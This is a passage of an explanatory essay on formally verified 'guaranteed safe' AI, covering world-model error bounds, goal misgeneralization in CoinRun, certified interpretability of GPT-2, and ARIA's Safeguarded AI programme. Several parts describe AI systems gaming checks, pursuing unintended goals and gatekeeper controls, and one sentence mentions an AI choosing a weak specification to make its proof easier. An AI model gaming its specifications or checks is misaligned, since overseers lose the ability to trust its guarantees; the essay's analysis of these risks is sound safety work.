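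The world model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a robot that makes 3,000 decisions in a five-minute run, the formula gives 99.7 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 5 percent if ε is one in a thousand. A year of continuous operation involves about 315 million decisions, so a 99 percent guarantee would require an ε of about three in a hundred billion. As with the wrong-model term in the union bound, someone has to estimate ε, and an estimate based on familiar conditions may be far too low for new ones.

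If the world model is a trained network, the generalization problem moves from the policy to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations. They propose keeping a distribution of models that fit the data. These models should disagree in situations the data don't cover, and the verifier can account for that disagreement. Exact calculations are usually infeasible, but approximations improve with more computing power. The proposal has the same weakness as selecting networks by disagreement, because all the candidate models may share a mistake.

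### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the world, which would be very hard to get. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

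Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" because scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

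Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to Goertzel. Current theories are extremely accurate in some domains, and the specification can require the system to stay within them. They acknowledge that this doesn't help with biology, because even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people. That depends on facts about human cells that can only come from observation. Since they acknowledge this limit, Dickson's charge of dismissal is not quite fair to them. But the limit also means that a guarantee about toxicity can be no better than the biological data behind it.

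They have three replies to the general claim that the world is too complex to model:

- **The model can include its own uncertainty.** The guarantee then becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is honest, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.
- **Dangerous AI would need good models too.** An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict their effects, so accurate models must be possible. However, the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover everything it might do. Its model may also be impossible for people to audit, and the paper concedes that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.
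- **Every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world.** A world model only makes them explicit. This seems right, and explicit assumptions are easier to monitor. But some strategies assume less than others. The trials of the racing car exposed the reflections without anyone having to model them.

Proponents differ in how much they claim. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on the approach, granted in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. It proposed using such AI to produce specifications and then solutions that people can certify. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace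 work on the safety of AI itself, partly because verified tools alone could not compete with generally capable AI.

### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

A system can also stay competent in new conditions while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues as evidence that this happens even when designers specify the goal correctly.

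In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often straight past the coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner instead.

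Suppose a verifier could handle CoinRun. The next table shows which specifications would distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the end of the level, if both are otherwise flawless.

| Specification | Coin-seeking agent | End-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch an obstacle | Proved | Proved |
| Reach the coin when it is at the end | Proved | Proved |
| Reach the coin wherever it is | Proved | Counterexample |

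Proofs of the first two specifications would not show which goal the agent had learned. The third would expose the wrong goal, but engineers who took their input ranges from the training data would never write it, because the coin was always in the same place there. Someone would first have to realise that the coin could be elsewhere, and anyone who realises this can move the coin and watch what the agent does, as Langosco and colleagues did. A verifier would be more useful if the agent went wrong at only a few of the possible positions.

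Guaranteed safe AI checks the agent's actions instead of its goal. A "gatekeeper" program blocks any action that lacks a proof of safety, regardless of how the AI was trained or what it is trying to achieve. In CoinRun, the gatekeeper could enforce a rule against finishing a level without the coin. This would work in new levels as long as the rule and the world model covered them.

A wrong goal also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is valid only if the limit on ε holds for the states the agent reaches. An agent that searches hard for permitted ways to achieve its goal may end up in states where the model is wrong, much as the Go adversary steered KataGo into positions that ordinary opponents rarely produced. An ε measured with a well-behaved agent could then be much too low.

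### What researchers have proved about language models

For a chatbot, even writing the specification is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts that the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

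Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a common way of interpreting a language model's internal state, in which researchers train a second network to imitate or reconstruct part of the model using features that people can label. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen pointed to microbes, and a safety auditor would have blocked the request. After the request was slightly reworded, the features pointed to workplace culture.

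For one such network on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either list. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap of 0.37 across layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence left 0.13. Other models and networks kept more of the overlap, but all of them lost a substantial part of it.

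They then used a verifier to limit how far the second network can stray from the part of the model it stands in for. Their method uses zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also uses, for certificates of fairness. A zonotope is the set of points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and each g is a direction in which the values can vary. Two quantities that depend on the same β stay linked, so the bounds are tighter than with separate intervals. The verifier encloses the possible inputs to a layer in such a set, pushes the set through both networks, and bounds the difference between their outputs.

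The proved bounds on the differences were large, especially in later layers. Attacks found large differences there too, so the bounds were not large only because they were loose. Retraining the second network to make it easier to verify cut the bound by about 90 percent in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable. It changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements.

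These proofs cover one layer at a time, in GPT-2 and larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B. Ladner and Althoff built the set of inputs for each layer from sampled sentences, so a rewording outside the sample may fall outside the set. They hope to link the layers into a proof about the whole model, but the verified set for layer 6 of GPT-2 was about five times too small for this.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 at once, while the small vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have about 70,000 parameters each. Each certificate is a claim that the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same if the numbers that represent the text change slightly. With changes limited to a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54 percent of 50 samples, but some of its certificates were unsound. Increasing a safety multiplier from 1.5 to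 2 removed all the known errors and lowered the certified share to 40 percent.

A multiplier that removes the known errors has been tested but not proved to work. The 450 error-free checks used only 150 different samples, so by the rule of three, up to 2 percent of samples could still produce a false certificate. Words are also separate points in the numerical space that represents them, so a tiny ball around one sentence may contain no other sentence. Certificates for digit images had the same problem.

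Statistical certificates can cover much larger models because they need only the model's outputs. The rule of three works for random prompts as well as test runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give rigorous limits on the probability of unsafe answers when they are very rare, and argues that earlier methods' estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. A limit based on random prompts applies only to the distribution they came from, so it doesn't cover new kinds of prompts like those people invented to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

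### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

Much of that plan has changed. ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine learning team because, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were likely to gain most of the needed abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers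 has also become less likely. Ammann says the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes. It says on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By December 2026, ARIA was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some of the theoretical work continues, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

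Software suits proofs better than the physical world does. A proof about a program can cover every input the program could receive, including unusual ones chosen by an attacker. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can model biology or society well enough for such proofs. The change of direction isn't evidence that they can't, because ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress rather than to any failure of modelling.

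### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made proofs and verifiers much easier to produce. The team behind Vibecheck wrote it with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026 and was one of five tools with no rejected answers in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the team's description, which lists several established techniques and a search method that may be new. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write their own proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

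The separate proof checkers described earlier also work on proofs written by AI. Dalrymple adds in the ARIA interview that such a checker is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

However, some true specifications may have no proof short enough for AI to produce. Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every true specification has a reasonably short proof only if the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by training networks that are easier to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes more practical obstacles, suggesting that AI may cut the cost of specifications and proofs but that large projects and organisational inertia could remain problems for some time.

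A computer-checked theorem can also depend on numbers that nobody has proved, as in *BlockCert* (2025). The theorem bounds the difference between a language model F and a copy F̂ that researchers extract from it block by block:

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · (Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … )

Here εᵢ is the copy's error in block i, and each L limits how much a later block can magnify that error. With 20 blocks and the same error ε in each, the total is at most 20ε if every L is 1, but about 6,600ε if every L is 1.5. Lean has checked the theorem. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the errors were measured on sample text and the L values are partly assumed, so *BlockCert* claims no guarantee for all inputs, and a better proof of the theorem wouldn't provide one.

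Proponents accept that making proofs easier to produce does not solve this problem. As proofs scale up, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions, along with monitors that check whether observations still fit the world model. Ammann also wants outsiders to be able to confirm that a proof is about the system in use.

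AI can help with specifications and world models too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to audit. But an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification. For example, a robot can satisfy a rule against reversing by standing still. How much of this work people can safely delegate depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. Ammann lists it as an open question whether current alignment methods will keep generalizing as AI becomes more capable, so the programme for replacing trust with proof still depends partly on unproven generalization.
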